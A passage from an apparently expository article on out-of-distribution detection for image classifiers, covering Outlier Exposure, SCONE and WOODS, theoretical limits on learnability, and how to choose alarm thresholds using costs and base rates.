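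An ideal network would not lose this accuracy. The uniform-target loss adds the same amount to every class probability, so the top label stays the same however low q is, but its lead shrinks. If q is 0.1, a ten-class prediction of 91% for truck and 1% for each other class becomes 18.1% and 9.1%, so a small error can change the label. The choice of datasets may also exaggerate the harm. STL-10 and much of CINIC-10 come from ImageNet, as does TIN-597, so the network may have learned to give low confidence on ImageNet photographs in general. That would not explain a drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

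The paper's deeper criticism is that a network trained this way still has no category for the unknown and can answer only with the known classes. The paper describes a reject class as the most natural correction, but expresses doubt that anyone can collect representative examples for it. In its example, a network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers in the reject class, rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice.

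This is a harsh test, because any serious collection of outliers would contain far more than two classes. The missing category also matters less than the paper suggests. Low confidence can itself mean "none of these", and in fair comparisons a reject class has detected outliers about as well as Outlier Exposure.

It is also debatable whether a classifier should accept every shifted image of a known class. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that the system should reject an image if a change makes the model's predictions unreliable, as some artefacts do when they cover the part of the image the model needs. In its experiments, naturally occurring artefacts greatly reduced accuracy. A fair evaluation therefore has to state which changes the classifier should tolerate.

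*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) presents SCONE, a method that is meant to preserve accuracy on shifted images while still detecting new classes. For example, a classifier trained to recognise cars in sunny weather should still recognise a car in snow but reject a deer. SCONE learns from an unlabelled mixture of all three kinds of image.

SCONE builds on WOODS, which rejects as much of an unlabelled mixture of images as it can while accepting most labelled normal images. If the labelled cars are sunny and the mixture contains snowy ones, this favours a boundary drawn tightly around the sunny cars. The snowy cars are then wrongly rejected, and the classifier's predictions for them become less confident. SCONE keeps the boundary at an energy of zero but requires normal images to have an energy below some negative limit. This leaves room between the normal images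 and the boundary for shifted images that resemble them.

A two-class example shows why the energy limit can protect accuracy. If the two logits are always equal and opposite, and the network classifies every normal image correctly with an energy below −5, the correct logit must lead by at least 10. If snow changes that lead by at most 6, the correct class still leads by at least 4. A limit of zero would not guarantee any such lead, because the energy of two opposite logits is always negative.

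On shifted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 84.7% with SCONE and 52.8% with WOODS. In a test with digits, where the mixture was 40% clothing images and 30% altered digits, SCONE classified 96.5% of the altered digits correctly and WOODS classified 88.1%. Accuracy on ordinary digits was almost unchanged, and both methods detected nearly all the clothing.

These results show that a loss can train a classifier to reject new classes while still classifying shifted images. They are weaker evidence that Outlier Exposure itself can do this, because SCONE needs unlabelled data that already contains the relevant shifts and outliers. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) instead uses one kind of uncertainty to detect new classes and another for shifted images. It reports the best detection among the methods it compares, with no loss of accuracy on shifted data.

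### Why no detector can learn to catch every outlier

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues ask whether one algorithm, trained only on labelled normal data, could work for all possible outliers. They call detection learnable if, as the training data grows, the algorithm's error approaches the lowest that its type of model can achieve, for every permitted combination of normal data and outliers.

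If normal data and outliers can overlap, outlier detection is not learnable for any useful type of model. Suppose that 10% of normal images and 30% of outliers are identical black frames. A detector has to accept all of these frames or reject them all. When outliers make up 10% of the inputs, accepting the frames causes errors on 3% of inputs and rejecting them causes errors on 9%. When outliers make up half the inputs, accepting causes errors on 15% and rejecting causes errors on 5%. The better choice depends on the proportion of outliers, which can't be determined from normal data alone.

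The problem remains even when normal inputs and outliers do not overlap. Suppose each input is a single number, and the training set contains 1,000 values between 0 and 1. Every number in that range might be normal, with all outliers above 5. Or only a million particular values might be normal, with the outliers in the gaps between them. The training set would look much the same in both cases, but a new input of 0.3712 would be normal in the first and could be an outlier in the second. More data could rule out the case with a million normal values, but not a similar case with a billion. Fang and colleagues prove a general form of this result for models of limited complexity, including ordinary neural networks of a fixed size.

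Outlier detection becomes learnable under suitable assumptions. For example, if every outlier is known to be more than 0.1 away from every normal value, a detector can accept any input within 0.1 of a training example. It will never accept an outlier, and it will reject fewer normal inputs as the training set grows. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable for far outliers like these, given suitable models. Near outliers may overlap with the normal data, so learning to detect them may be impossible.

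Detection is also learnable, given large enough networks and no overlap, if there are finitely many possible inputs. Digital images meet this condition, but that helps little in practice, since there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels. A more useful condition applies when there are finitely many possible sources of normal data. For each source, a single model must come close to the lowest possible error both on the normal data and on every kind of outlier that might accompany it.

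Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the impossibility results to AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, so choosing a threshold is not the only source of difficulty. They conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more hopeful conclusion using a weaker definition of learnability, which lets the amount of data needed depend on the distribution. Even under this definition, and with no restriction on the model, it is not enough that the outliers and normal data don't overlap. Detection is learnable if the outliers also keep a minimum distance from the normal data, or if one of the two distributions has a sufficiently smooth density. They suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have such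 favourable properties.

The theorems do not predict failure on any particular dataset, and they do not cover algorithms that also train on outliers. But training on outliers helps only if those outliers have something in common with the ones that appear later.

### False alarms and the choice of threshold

Low confidence prevents harm only if it leads to a different action, such as a second test or a referral to a person. A system that always acts on the top label will treat a picture of a house number as a truck whether its confidence in that label is 11% or 99%.

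Outliers are often rare, which makes most alarms false. Suppose a system receives 1,000 outliers and 999,000 normal images. The usual threshold accepts 95% of normal images, so it wrongly flags 49,950 of them. Even if the detector catches every outlier, only about 2% of its alarms are correct.

Real detectors do worse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that, at this threshold, detecting outliers by confidence missed an average of 66.5% of them across 14 ImageNet models. At that miss rate, the system would catch 335 outliers, and fewer than 1% of its alarms would be genuine.

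The in-distribution probability, q, also depends on how common outliers are, as the formula in Bitterwolf and colleagues shows. Suppose an image is 50 times as likely under the outlier distribution as under the normal one. In a training pool with equal numbers of both, q is 1/51, or about 2%. If only one input in 1,000 is an outlier in deployment, q is 999/(999 + 50), or about 95%. A discriminator trained on the equal pool would assign the image about a 98% probability of being an outlier, even though in deployment it is probably normal.

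A sensible threshold therefore takes account of both the outlier rate and the cost of each error. Let A be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed outlier. Flagging an input has the lower expected cost when $(1-q)M > qA$, which for one outlier in 1,000 means

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > 999\,\frac{A}{M}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, flagging an input is worthwhile only when the input is at least 999 times as likely under the outlier distribution as under the training distribution. If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio of 2 is enough.

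The table applies this to a made-up detector with three possible thresholds. Costs are totals for the million images, with each false alarm costing 1 unit.

| Normal images flagged | Outliers caught | False alarms | Outliers missed | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 100 | Cost if a miss costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 49,950 | 100 | 50,950 | 59,950 | 99,950 |
| 1% | 70% | 9,990 | 300 | 12,990 | 39,990 | 159,990 |
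| 0.1% | 40% | 999 | 600 | 6,999 | 60,999 | 300,999 |
| No detector | 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |

Each of the three thresholds gives the lowest total cost at one of the miss costs. When a miss costs 10 units, the two thresholds that flag more images give a higher total cost than using no detector. All three rows describe the same detector with the same AUROC, so AUROC doesn't indicate which threshold to use.

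An operator can predict the workload from false alarms by measuring their rate on normal data, but can only guess how many unforeseen outliers the detector will catch. Some false alarms are still useful, because the normal images that a confidence-based detector flags are mostly ambiguous ones, which the classifier is more likely to have mislabelled.
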